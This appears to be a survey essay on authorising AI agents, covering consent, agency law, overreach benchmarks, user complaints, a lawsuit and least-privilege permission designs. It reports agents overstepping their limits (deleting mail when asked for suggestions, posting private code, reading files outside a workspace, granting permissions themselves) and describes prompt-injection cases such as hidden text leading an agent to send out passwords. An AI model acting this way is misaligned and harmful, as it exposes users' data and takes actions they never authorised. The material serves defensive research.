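The typed request fits this definition well because it names the material, the period and the result. The earlier mailbox connection fits it poorly because one click covered all the user's mail, for any purpose, until the user revoked it. The user said and did nothing to signify agreement to forward the bank statement, and their earlier approval of a scope called "send email" is too general to count as agreement. Revoking access can't undo the forwarding, so users have to be able to refuse before an agent sends, pays or deletes.

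The definition is more useful for judging whether a user's consent is valid than for working out which actions an ordinary request covers. Consent is also only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, so a company can often process a user's mail lawfully without it, for example to perform a contract. The law also offers little guidance on matters that don't involve personal data, such as how much an agent may spend.

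The law of agency deals with that second problem, because it covers people who act for others, such as employees, brokers and lawyers. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents. The paper starts from the American Law Institute's summary of US law, in which an agent acts for a principal and "subject to the principal's control". Under that summary, an agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. This includes steps that the task needs but nobody mentioned, so the assistant may open the airline's confirmation and check the time zone. It may not forward the statement, and the stranger's email doesn't change that, because only the principal can give it authority.

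A human assistant could apply this test easily, but it depends on the agent's reasonable belief about what the user wants, and a prompt injection works by corrupting that belief. The law also treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so the software has no legal duties to the user. A principal can sometimes be bound by an act they never authorised if they gave the other side good reason to think the agent had authority. A shop that received an order from the user's own account might well argue that the user had done so.

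Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which Wijesekera and colleagues applied to phones, is a way to judge flows of information. Each flow is defined by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. An airline tells a passenger the departure time so that the passenger can catch the plane, and copying the time into the passenger's own calendar keeps the same recipient and respects those terms. Forwarding a statement that a bank sent in confidence to a stranger changes the recipient and breaks the terms.

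The theory also covers a problem that agency law might not. Suppose the user's whole team can see the calendar, and the flight is to a job interview. The user asked for the entry, so the assistant had authority to create it, but colleagues would learn information that the airline had emailed only to the passenger. A thoughtful human assistant would mark the entry private or ask the user.

Contextual integrity, however, does not cover some clear cases of overreach. In a hypothetical example from Zhang and colleagues, a user named Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list but also archives several threads and deletes a few promotions. No information goes to the wrong person and she loses nothing important, but the agent has acted when she asked only for suggestions.

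For most actions, agency law provides the most useful question, which is whether the user would have wanted this done, given what they said. The conditions from data protection law help decide how much an explicit approval adds to the answer. Contextual integrity matters most when the action affects other people.

### What a request leaves unsaid

A conventional permission sets a limit that code can check, but a request in ordinary language mostly describes a result and leaves the limits to common sense. People don't add "and don't forward my bank statement" to a request about a flight, and they couldn't list everything else they don't want the agent to do.

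Zhang and colleagues identified 14 kinds of pressure that can lead an agent to exceed a limit, and five of them come from the user's own instructions or settings. A request may name an outcome without saying where to stop, contain a phrase with two sensible readings, or set conflicting goals without ranking them. An instruction from an earlier conversation may seem to still apply, or a standing setting may contradict the user's latest request.

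Even careful readers disagree about what a user's request permits. In one test task, a user asked an agent to send the performance dates from some show records to a booking agent. The agent sent the dates along with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator thought the extra details went beyond the request, while the AI model judging the same run treated them as harmless context. Both readings are defensible given the user's wording.

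The problem is worst when the request points to another text. Someone who tells an agent to "do what the document says" has let the document's author write the instructions. If an attacker has edited the document, the planted step is, read literally, part of the user's request, whereas the stranger's email conflicted with it. A check that compared each action with the user's words might therefore allow the step. People often make such requests, for example by asking an agent to follow a setup guide or deal with whatever the accountant needs.

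Agency law sensibly holds that a user who asks an agent to follow a document authorises only the steps they would reasonably expect it to contain. A user would expect a setup guide to include installing software, but not collecting saved passwords. Their agreement to any step they wouldn't expect would be neither specific nor informed. But applying this rule requires a good sense of what setup guides normally contain, and an attacker will try to write a step that seems to belong in one.

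### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues built a set of tests, AuthorizationBench, to measure how often agents go beyond what their users authorised. They began with 44 real cases of overreach from online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers, and turned each case into an "authorisation contract". Each contract contains the user's instruction, the completion criteria for the task, and the out-of-authorisation actions, which are the things the agent in the original case did and shouldn't have.

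In one contract, the user wants to know why some code won't compile and authorises the agent to consult a forum, but not to post there from the user's account. During a test, an agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix to the user. The agent completed the task but exceeded its authorisation, and the benchmark scores the two separately.

The researchers made 242 more tasks by changing one feature of an existing task at a time, such as its setting, the harm at stake or the pressure on the agent. The resulting 286 tasks cover ten areas, including travel, finance and health care. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three harnesses (the software that surrounds a model and runs its tool calls), for a total of 6,864 runs. An AI model judged the runs, and in a sample of 100 it agreed with a human annotator 97 times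 on whether the agent had overreached.

The sandbox, an isolated imitation of real apps and files, was designed to let agents take forbidden actions. For example, an agent could delete files it had no permission to delete. Every task could also be finished legitimately. The benchmark therefore measures how models behave when only their own judgement restrains them. A product that blocked such actions in code could do much better with the same model.

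The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Agents also overstepped in 1,209 of the 6,327 runs they completed. In one unfinished run, a user asked for the quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace. The agent searched the home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file there and ran out of steps.

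The 19.2% reported by Zhang and colleagues is best read as the rate at which agents overstep in awkward situations. Every task in their benchmark comes from a case in which an agent overstepped, or from a variation on one, and includes something that pushes the agent towards doing it again. Everyday errands are probably easier, so their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised is too strong. The benchmark can also miss overreach, because it checks only for the actions listed in each contract and limits each run to five minutes.

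Some of the pressures were malicious, such as a planted command or a forged policy that seemed to extend the agent's authority. Others were ordinary, such as a permitted method that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or an urgent-looking item next to the ones the user had asked about. The researchers compared the two kinds using 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure was malicious. Every model overreached more under ordinary pressure.

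| Model | Malicious injection | Ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All four | 17.6% | 23.5% |

One likely reason is that developers train models to resist planted commands, while a shortcut or a nearby task can look like diligence. The result shows that stopping every injection would still leave much of the overreach. But injections are not necessarily the smaller danger, because all the models faced the same prepared attacks, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting a message until it works and can choose the most damaging action available.

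Potential harm didn't reliably restrain the agents either. In 91 other pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it wouldn't. That difference could be due to chance. A test that counted only harmful outcomes would have missed more than a third of all the overreach.

Agents could also consult the user, who was played by another AI model. They did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for the model, harness, effort and subject area. Asking may still not be the cause, because an agent that notices a doubtful step may be more likely both to ask and to hold back. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user most often, in 45.6% of its runs, but had the second-highest rate of overreach under ordinary pressure.

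The simulated user was also unusually reliable. It replied whenever the agent asked, never tired, and had instructions to refuse every action on the forbidden list. By contrast, the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only about one in seven dangerous commands. Asking real people would probably help less, and Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real users before anyone concludes that consultation caused the lower rate.

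### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) starts from what users objected to, whereas the benchmark used a definition of overreach set in advance. The study searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for delegation failures, in which an agent handles a task in a way that departs from the user's expectations. It excluded general grumbling and cases where the agent wasn't capable enough.

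The researchers drafted a list of categories from 120 posts, then used a language model to search larger samples for anything they had missed. This gave them 23 categories in seven groups. A model then applied the categories to the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers compared its labels with human ones and found that nearly all the failures it flagged were genuine, but that it missed about a third of the genuine failures.

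The largest groups of failures were wasted time and money (29.0%) and not following instructions or an agreed plan (26.8%). Another 15.7% concerned the limits of the agent's authority. Nearly half of those involved work outside the task, and most of the rest involved consequential steps that the agent took without asking. Users reported 276 failures to ask and only 81 cases of asking too much. This difference is weak evidence for adding more prompts, because users can often turn off prompts that annoy them but may well write a post if they lose files. Mittal and colleagues warn against using the counts to judge how common each failure is.

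Seventy-three people who used agents often, most of them in software or research, were given written scenarios, and each rated five of the failure categories. The failures they considered most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. Bypassing a security control and exposing information ranked as the most severe. Only 1 of 14 people said they had experienced an information exposure, though a user could easily never hear about a leak.

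Participants' most common long-term remedy for a failure was to reword their instructions. Those who had experienced a failure favoured rewording or checking by hand more than those who were only imagining one, who were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. Rewording is quick and often works, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply. Ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common complaint among the Reddit posts, at 13.0%.

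### What a user cannot agree to alone

A user can authorise an agent to do only what the user may do, and much of the information an agent handles, such as the messages in an inbox, is partly about other people. If a friend writes about an illness, the user can't consent on the friend's behalf, because under EU law consent covers data about the person who gives it. The law exempts purely personal and household activity, so the user probably breaks no rule by having software read the message. The exemption doesn't cover the company running the assistant, which needs a legal ground other than the user's consent to process the friend's data.

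Asking every correspondent for permission would be absurd. Contextual integrity suggests the more practical approach of relying on what correspondents already expect. People who send email today expect the recipient's software to sort it, search it and perhaps summarise it, but they don't expect an agent to repeat it to somebody else. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who saw an agent reveal real customers' names, reservation times and party sizes. The user's approval could not have made that disclosure proper. The same is true of the Australian gym booking, where the assistant took another customer's place off a waiting list.

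Websites have an interest too, and a US lawsuit is testing how far it extends. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop for a user. The agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store. Amazon could have blocked the agent if the browser announced when a user had switched it on, but Perplexity chose not to have the browser do this. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

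In March 2026 the trial judge ordered a temporary halt. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier case about Power Ventures, a company that had sent messages through Facebook with users' permission. An appeals court had held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. On this reasoning, a customer's permission to enter an account isn't enough if the site has refused.

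The appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the hacking law punishes a person who enters a computer, and that the agent is "a tool, not a person". On the evidence so far, the user was the one entering Amazon's computers, with the agent's help, and Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's. The court was also wary of Amazon's reading of the law because it could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping the agent get in.

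Smith states that the decision creates no general legal regime for agents and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its agent does. This includes cases where the agent does something its user never asked for, which matter most for prompt injection. According to a footnote, Amazon can still control access through the terms it sets for its own customers.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against what it calls the rogue actions of agents (MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, Meta's personal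 agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service.

Amazon has commercial reasons for all this. It has launched its own shopping agents, and Perplexity argues that the lawsuit is an attempt to suppress a competitor that gets around Amazon's advertising. The appeals court found limited evidence of security risks to the store. But Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself has some merit whatever its motives, because a site can't decide whether to accept an agent it can't recognise.

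If the contract argument succeeds, users will be more exposed than they were under the hacking claim. The appeals court treated the agent's visit as the user's own, and the user had accepted Amazon's conditions. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated terms "to which our customers have agreed". Many had probably never read those terms, so their agreement was hardly better informed than the average tap on a permission prompt.

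## How narrowly can an agent's access be drawn?

A user who asks an assistant to add a flight to their calendar has agreed to very little access, but the assistant's token may give it access to the whole mailbox. Narrower permissions can close some of that gap, and how much depends on the unit in which a system grants access. The table applies eight units to this example and adds a stranger's email that asks the assistant to forward a bank statement.

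| Unit of access | What it would allow in the errand | What it costs the user to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account | Anything the user can do with mail and the calendar, including forwarding the statement | One sign-in per account |
| OAuth scope | Reading every message in the mailbox and editing any calendar event | Accepting a list of scopes |
| Tool | Any mailbox search and any new entry, but no forwarding if the user leaves out the sending tool | Choosing from a long list of tools |
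| Tool with restricted arguments | Searches from Monday to today, and entries without guests | A rule for every argument that matters |
| Resource | This week's messages and one month of the calendar, through any tool | Picking the data and an action such as "read" |
| Consequence | Reading private information, but never sending or spending | A few plain-language choices |
| Task | The searches and the single entry that the request implies | Nothing extra, if software interprets the request correctly |
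| Period | Whatever the other limits allow, until the time runs out | Choosing an end point, then answering again after it |

Finer OAuth scopes can only partly narrow an agent's access. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope names a kind of operation and leaves out the details. "Create calendar events" lets an agent add either the user's flight or a false appointment, and the calendar service can't determine which one the user wanted. No scope can require that the flight entry's time match the time in the airline's email, because that condition links data in two services.

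Limiting an agent by tool has a similar weakness. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three software kits for building agents. By default, all three limited which tools a model could call but did not reauthorise each call with its actual arguments. A sending tool that the user allows for answering a colleague will therefore also accept the stranger's address.

Restricting the arguments would stop that, but somebody has to write the restrictions. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined ten applications, each with between 32 and 247 methods, or operations that a program can request. Its system is deliberately coarser than this, because people asked to approve every detail might stop reading.

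Access limited to a single task most closely matches what the user agreed to. *Beyond OAuth* describes PAuth, software that works out from the user's request which operations the task needs, including their details. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended. It also recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users, not only blocked attacks.

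It helps to set the limit before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a way to do this for coding agents. A model predicts what access the task will need, and ordinary code turns the prediction into a limit before the agent sees the project's files or any tool output. In the errand, the stranger's message would arrive too late to raise the limit. The airline's message would also arrive too late, so a limit set in advance would have to allow an entry on any plausible date.

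### Granting access to part of a calendar

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources, so the same permission applies whether an agent uses a calendar's programming interface or its web page. Each application describes its data as a tree and lists the actions that can be taken on it. The calendar's tree runs from year to month to day, and its actions are read, write (changing or deleting events) and create. A permission pairs a place in the tree with one action. For example, permission to read June 2026 covers every day in that month.

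AC4A intercepts each tool call the agent makes and passes the call's name and arguments to a "permission function" that the application supplies. This function returns the permissions the call needs. For a request to list events from 1 to 31 January 2024, it returns read access to January 2024.

A second function, `resource_difference`, takes something the call needs and something the user has granted, and returns the part of the need that the grant doesn't cover. AC4A subtracts each grant in turn from what remains, and allows the call only if nothing is left. Suppose the agent wants to read data for 28 June to 3 July 2026, and the user has granted read access to June. The application rounds the dates up to whole months, so the call needs June and July. Subtracting June leaves July, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user what is missing. If the user then grants July, the agent can try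 again and AC4A will allow the call.

AC4A repeats this check for each action separately. In the paper's flight-booking demonstration, an agent allowed to read June's calendar entries could not see July's or add an event on 29 June. It needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read the credit card. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand, so the demonstration shows that the check works but not how often it would interrupt users in everyday use.

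The check can only distinguish between calls using the details that the permission function examines. The paper's sample function for a calendar uses the call's name, start time and duration. It would therefore require the same permission for a private entry as for one that invited an outsider, and the stranger could still get the bank statement out through an invitation. A developer could treat guests as a separate resource, but would have to anticipate the need. Spending limits are awkward too, because AC4A can't express "checkout under $200" without modelling it as a separate kind of resource.

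For web pages, a configuration file lists which parts of the page show protected data, and AC4A hides those parts from the agent. Anything missing from the file stays visible, which is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. A site redesign can therefore expose protected data by leaving the file out of date. Michael and Roesner also don't count AC4A as deterministic enforcement, because the functions come from third parties and could call an AI model.

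### Finding the smallest sufficient set of scopes

MiniScope keeps a service's existing scopes and tries to give an agent the fewest permissions its task requires. It starts from the service's documentation, which lists the scopes that authorise each method. If every method in one scope also belongs to another, MiniScope places the narrower scope beneath the broader one. The agent then submits a plan, and MiniScope selects the least permissive set of scopes that covers it.

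Choosing the narrowest scope for each method separately can produce the wrong answer, because several scopes often authorise the same method. This is true of 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. Zhu and colleagues therefore use integer programming, a technique for finding the best combination of whole-number choices, here yes or no, under stated constraints. Each scope v gets a variable x(v), equal to 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it authorises. The problem is to

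minimise the sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes v,

subject to the sum of x(v) ≥ 1, for each call in the plan, over the scopes that authorise that call.

The constraint means that at least one selected scope must authorise each call. For example, suppose the assistant must check when the user is free and then create an event, and the calendar offers four scopes.

| Scope | Methods authorised (cost) | Can check free times | Can create events |
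|---|---|---|---|
| F: see free times, including colleagues' | 2 | Yes | No |
| R: read the calendar | 5 | Yes | No |
| E: edit the user's events | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| C: full control | 12 | Yes | Yes |

Writing each letter for the scope's 0-or-1 variable, the problem becomes

minimise 2F + 5R + 6E + 12C,

subject to F + R + E + C ≥ 1 (checking free times) and E + C ≥ 1 (creating the event).

Creating the event requires E or C, and E has half the weight of C. E also covers the check on free times, so the best choice is E alone, with a weight of 6. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would have selected both F and E, with a total weight of 8, and let the assistant see colleagues' free times unnecessarily.

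Zhu and colleagues applied the method to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods let it change and delete email, although the interface advertised only reading. These findings date from late 2025, and the companies may have changed the requests since.

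MiniScope calculates the smallest grant for the agent's plan, which may not be the plan the user wanted. If the stranger's message leads the assistant to add "forward the statement", MiniScope will work out the least access needed to forward it and ask the user to approve. The user then has a chance to refuse, because permission to read mail doesn't cover sending it. But if the user has already allowed sending for another task, MiniScope won't ask. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope does not stop an attack that stays within existing scopes.

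Counting methods is also a crude measure of danger, because reading a setting and deleting a mailbox each count as one. MiniScope treats two Google Calendar scopes as equivalent because they authorise the same methods, though one covers public events and the other covers events the user owns. Developers can substitute another measure, but they then have to decide how many times reading a setting is as bad as deleting a mailbox once.

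Sometimes there is no single smallest grant of access. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives an example from BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two scopes would each let an agent read a project's basic details. The first authorises 286 methods across 10 services, including some that change BigQuery data. The second authorises 565 methods across 27 services but is read-only. Neither scope includes everything the other allows. The first is smaller by number of methods, but somebody worried about damaged data would prefer the second.

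Xu found the same kind of tie in 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's mail, calendar and other services, and in 3.2% of comparable tasks on Google's. The tasks came from the companies' published tables, not from what agents do in practice, so the rates in actual use could be quite different. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That could work for a company administrator, but most people with a mail assistant would have little basis for choosing.

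### Translating tools into everyday consequences

People find it easier to say that an assistant should never spend money than to choose among Google's permission scopes. A consequence rule like this covers every tool that can spend money, including tools the user connects later. But software has to identify those tools, and developers name them in many different ways.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether a language model could do the sorting. The model read each tool's name, description and list of inputs, then labelled what the tool could do, how sensitive its data was and whether the tool affected anyone besides the user. For comparison, three people independently labelled 120 tools. The researcher used 20 tools to refine the model's instructions and kept the other 100 for the test.

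On the 100 unseen tools, the model's full set of action labels matched the human set 69% of the time, and its label for the main action matched 90% of the time. The 90% figure can hide a serious mistake. For example, a calendar tool that can also email invitations both creates and sends. If the model labels it only "create", the main action is right, but a rule against sending won't stop the tool from emailing invitations.

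The study then simulated a user who chose "never" for each kind of action in turn. The model's mistakes allowed 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the share wrongly allowed only to 11%, because the model was usually confident when it was wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level that triggered a question.

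The test set deliberately included many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so a typical collection might produce fewer errors. But every description was honest, so the study did not test whether someone could get a tool past a "never" rule by writing a misleading one. Simpler methods matched the full set of labels much less often. Sorting tools into broad OAuth-style levels such as read and write did so for only 16.7% of the 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model.

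A 14% miss rate is far too high for a rule called "never", though it would be tolerable in a feature that suggested settings for a person to check. Having people check the labels of common tools once, for all users, would probably help more than improving the model's guesses. The labels still wouldn't distinguish one call from another, because they describe what a tool can do in general.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

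Each permission in the errand looks harmless on its own. An assistant can't leak the bank statement if it can only read mail, or if it can send mail but has never seen the statement. The leak requires private data, text from a stranger and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises users to avoid that combination altogether.

Reviewing permissions one by one doesn't reveal which are dangerous in combination, and a single connector can grant them all. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a service where programmers store and discuss code, that could read public comments, open private projects and publish proposed changes. An attacker could leave a comment instructing the agent to copy private material into a proposed change, then read it there. An agent can also leak data without a tool for sending it, because a request to load an image can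 carry stolen text in the image's web address.

The advice is hard to follow for email. An inbox contains both private data and strangers' text, so an agent that can also reply has all three, and many people want an assistant specifically to reply for them. The rule also covers only theft, as Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). A planted instruction might instead cause the agent to delete files or make a purchase.

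Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these harms. Until prompt injections can be reliably detected and refused, it would limit an agent to at most two of three things in one session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

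The two rules differ on the flight errand, in which the assistant reads mail from strangers in a private mailbox and creates a calendar entry. If the calendar tool can't invite guests, nothing leaves the account, and Willison's rule lets the assistant work alone. Under Meta's rule, creating the entry counts as a change, so somebody should check it first. The check would catch a false appointment a stranger planted, but it adds one more approval prompt.

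Meta's example, an email assistant, can satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, working without access to private data, or sending only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A list of trusted recipients seems best for most users because it blocks emails to a stranger's address without asking anyone to read a prompt. Meta acknowledges that a user might confirm a warning without thinking, and that background tasks don't suit frequent human approval.

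Willison praised Meta's rule, but in an addition to *New prompt injection papers* he pointed out a flaw. Meta's diagram marks an agent as safe if it reads untrustworthy text and can change things but has no access to private or sensitive systems. Such an agent can still do harm, for instance by posting abuse on a public page. Adding an exception for this combination would make the rule less simple, and its simplicity is what makes it useful. The rule works better for warning about the worst combinations than for showing that the others are safe.

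Agents can still combine permissions that have been divided among them. Willison reports an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Text in a one-pixel font on a web page led the main agent to gather passwords and code, then use a separate browser agent to send them to a malicious site. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations of permissions across all of an organisation's agents before they run. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, would prohibit certain combinations by policy.

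### Why access grows and how it can expire

An agent may need a permission for one step of a task but not for the next. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count the permissions that an agent holds at each step but doesn't need for that step. For example, an assistant might have to read mail, create a calendar entry and then message a colleague, with each step needing one permission.

| How the system grants access | Excess at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
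|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three permissions at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each when first needed, then kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each when needed, then withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting each permission only when it is needed halves the total, but at the last step the assistant still holds the same two leftover permissions unless they are withdrawn. Yu and colleagues also ran a small language model through a simulated email task, with a planted instruction to send a second message after the legitimate one. The model sent the second message in all nine attacked runs where permissions persisted, and in none of the three where each permission ended with its step. All the legitimate work went through.

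That is a best case because the researchers told the system in advance which permission each step needed. A real product would have to work this out during the task.

If permissions don't expire, access mostly grows, because people notice a missing permission much sooner than an unnecessary one, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed. Developers also have an incentive to request broad access at the start, so that no task stops halfway. Dimova and colleagues found that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web requested scopes they didn't need, according to *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025). *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages that teach an agent new tasks, and confirmed that 6,590 could take actions beyond what the user's task required.

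Models can make this worse by choosing more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models on 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the models chose the more powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

Even systems designed for least privilege are better at adding access than removing it. When MiniScope needs more scopes, it keeps every existing grant and makes the smallest addition it can. In the calendar example, a user who had granted R, permission to read the calendar, would end up with both R and E, although E alone is enough. AC4A keeps permissions until the user removes them, so permission to change one event on a given day could later let the agent delete another. Even removing a permission may not end the access. If the user has granted access to both October and the whole of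 2026, the agent can still access October after the user deletes the October permission.

MiniScope discards permissions at the end of a session unless the user chose "Always allow". This is a sensible default, but users get more requests when permissions expire sooner. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, a user who always chose "Always allow" had to answer only the first few requests, whereas one who always chose "Allow once" had to keep answering them throughout.

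## How should a request be shown so that a user can judge it?

Narrow access reduces what an agent can do without asking, but someone still has to answer the remaining requests. Some systems avoid asking by treating an action the user would take anyway as permission. For example, picking a photo to attach to a message gives the app permission to use that photo.

### When the user's own action is the grant

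*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) built this idea into an experimental operating system. Normally an app draws its own camera button, and the operating system can't tell whether anyone pressed it. In this design, the app leaves a space on its screen and the system places a trusted button there, called an access control gadget. When the user presses it, a trusted program takes the picture and gives it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't use the permission later, when the camera points at something else.

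The user must have seen the button and pressed it themselves. The core of the operating system therefore stops apps from drawing over the button, and activates it only after it has been fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds, so that an app can't slide it under a finger that is already moving. Apps also can't generate clicks on the button. A malicious app can still draw a fake button, but pressing it grants nothing.

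File picking works the same way. A trusted window lists the user's files, and the app receives only the one the user chooses. For longer access, such as recording video, the user presses once to start the permission and again to end it.

The researchers examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 91 needed sensitive resources only in direct response to something the user did. Only five needed permanent access once the researchers allowed for scheduled tasks and similar workarounds. They also reviewed known browser flaws involving access to users' resources, and judged that the design would have eliminated 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox. An app could still trick users into granting access. For example, a game of noughts and crosses could use location buttons as its noughts, so that a player would share their location by making a move.

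Chrome now has a partial version of this design. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) describes a location button that the browser controls inside a web page, with rules on contrast, size and transparency so that a site can't disguise it. A similar button for the camera and microphone followed in June. Unlike in the 2012 design, the user still sees a permission prompt after clicking, but it appears when they have just asked for the feature.

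*Page Embedded Permission Control* (2024), the notes of a discussion at W3C, the web's main standards body, reports early trial results in which people decided 25–30% faster, made more one-time grants and granted no smaller a share of requests. *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element* (Viana and Le, 2026) reports Cisco's finding that people who had first refused access later succeeded in granting it about 10% of the time with ordinary prompts and more than 65% of the time with the new button. That helps someone who blocked their microphone by accident before a meeting. But the results don't show that people became better at refusing requests they should refuse, because the companies measured how often people got a feature working.

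The approach works well for controlling an agent's inputs. A user could open the airline's message and press a trusted "add to calendar" button, which would give the assistant that message and permission to add one calendar entry. The stranger's email would never reach the model. However, the user in the example wanted the assistant to find the flight, and when an agent chooses its own next step, there is no user action for the system to interpret.

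An agent that operates the screen could press the permission buttons itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) inserted Android-style permission requests into phone tasks carried out by four models. During calendar tasks, the models granted 26 of 32 requests that appeared to come from the calendar app and none of 32 otherwise identical requests that appeared to come from a music app. Those choices may have been sensible, but nobody had consulted the user. The paper suggests separating the job of completing a task from that of approving permissions. Roesner's rule that only physical input counts as the user's would do that, provided the operating system didn't treat the agent's clicks as physical input.

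The user can still take the last step. If the assistant drafts a reply and leaves it open, pressing "Send" grants permission for exactly that message. This protects the user only if they read the draft first, so a trusted button such as "Send" has the same weakness as an approval prompt.

### What the request should contain

Many approval prompts show the command to be run instead of its effect. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a dense shell script. Almost anyone could have judged the script's effect, which was a one-word change to one file. The same fault contributed to 31 of the paper's 290 reports of file damage.

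An accurate description of the next action can still omit what the user needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing what went into the file several steps earlier.

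Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different kind of prompt. Every participant decided on 12 requests, half of which broke limits the user had set.

| Contents of the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool call added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
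| User's original limits and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the same facts around a consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the true benefit could be zero. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the stated consequence.

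Even with the best prompt, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The conditions favoured careful reading, since participants had nothing else to do and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Answering a hundred such prompts a day, at 33 seconds each, would take 55 minutes, so they make sense only for the few actions that warrant that much time.

Ordinary code should write the facts in the permission prompt, because anything the model has read can influence its summary. The stranger's email could contain an instruction to describe forwarding the bank statement as "sending your itinerary". In Hossain and colleagues' design, a recorder outside the agent logs each tool call with its actual arguments and effects, and the prompt uses that log instead of the agent's account.

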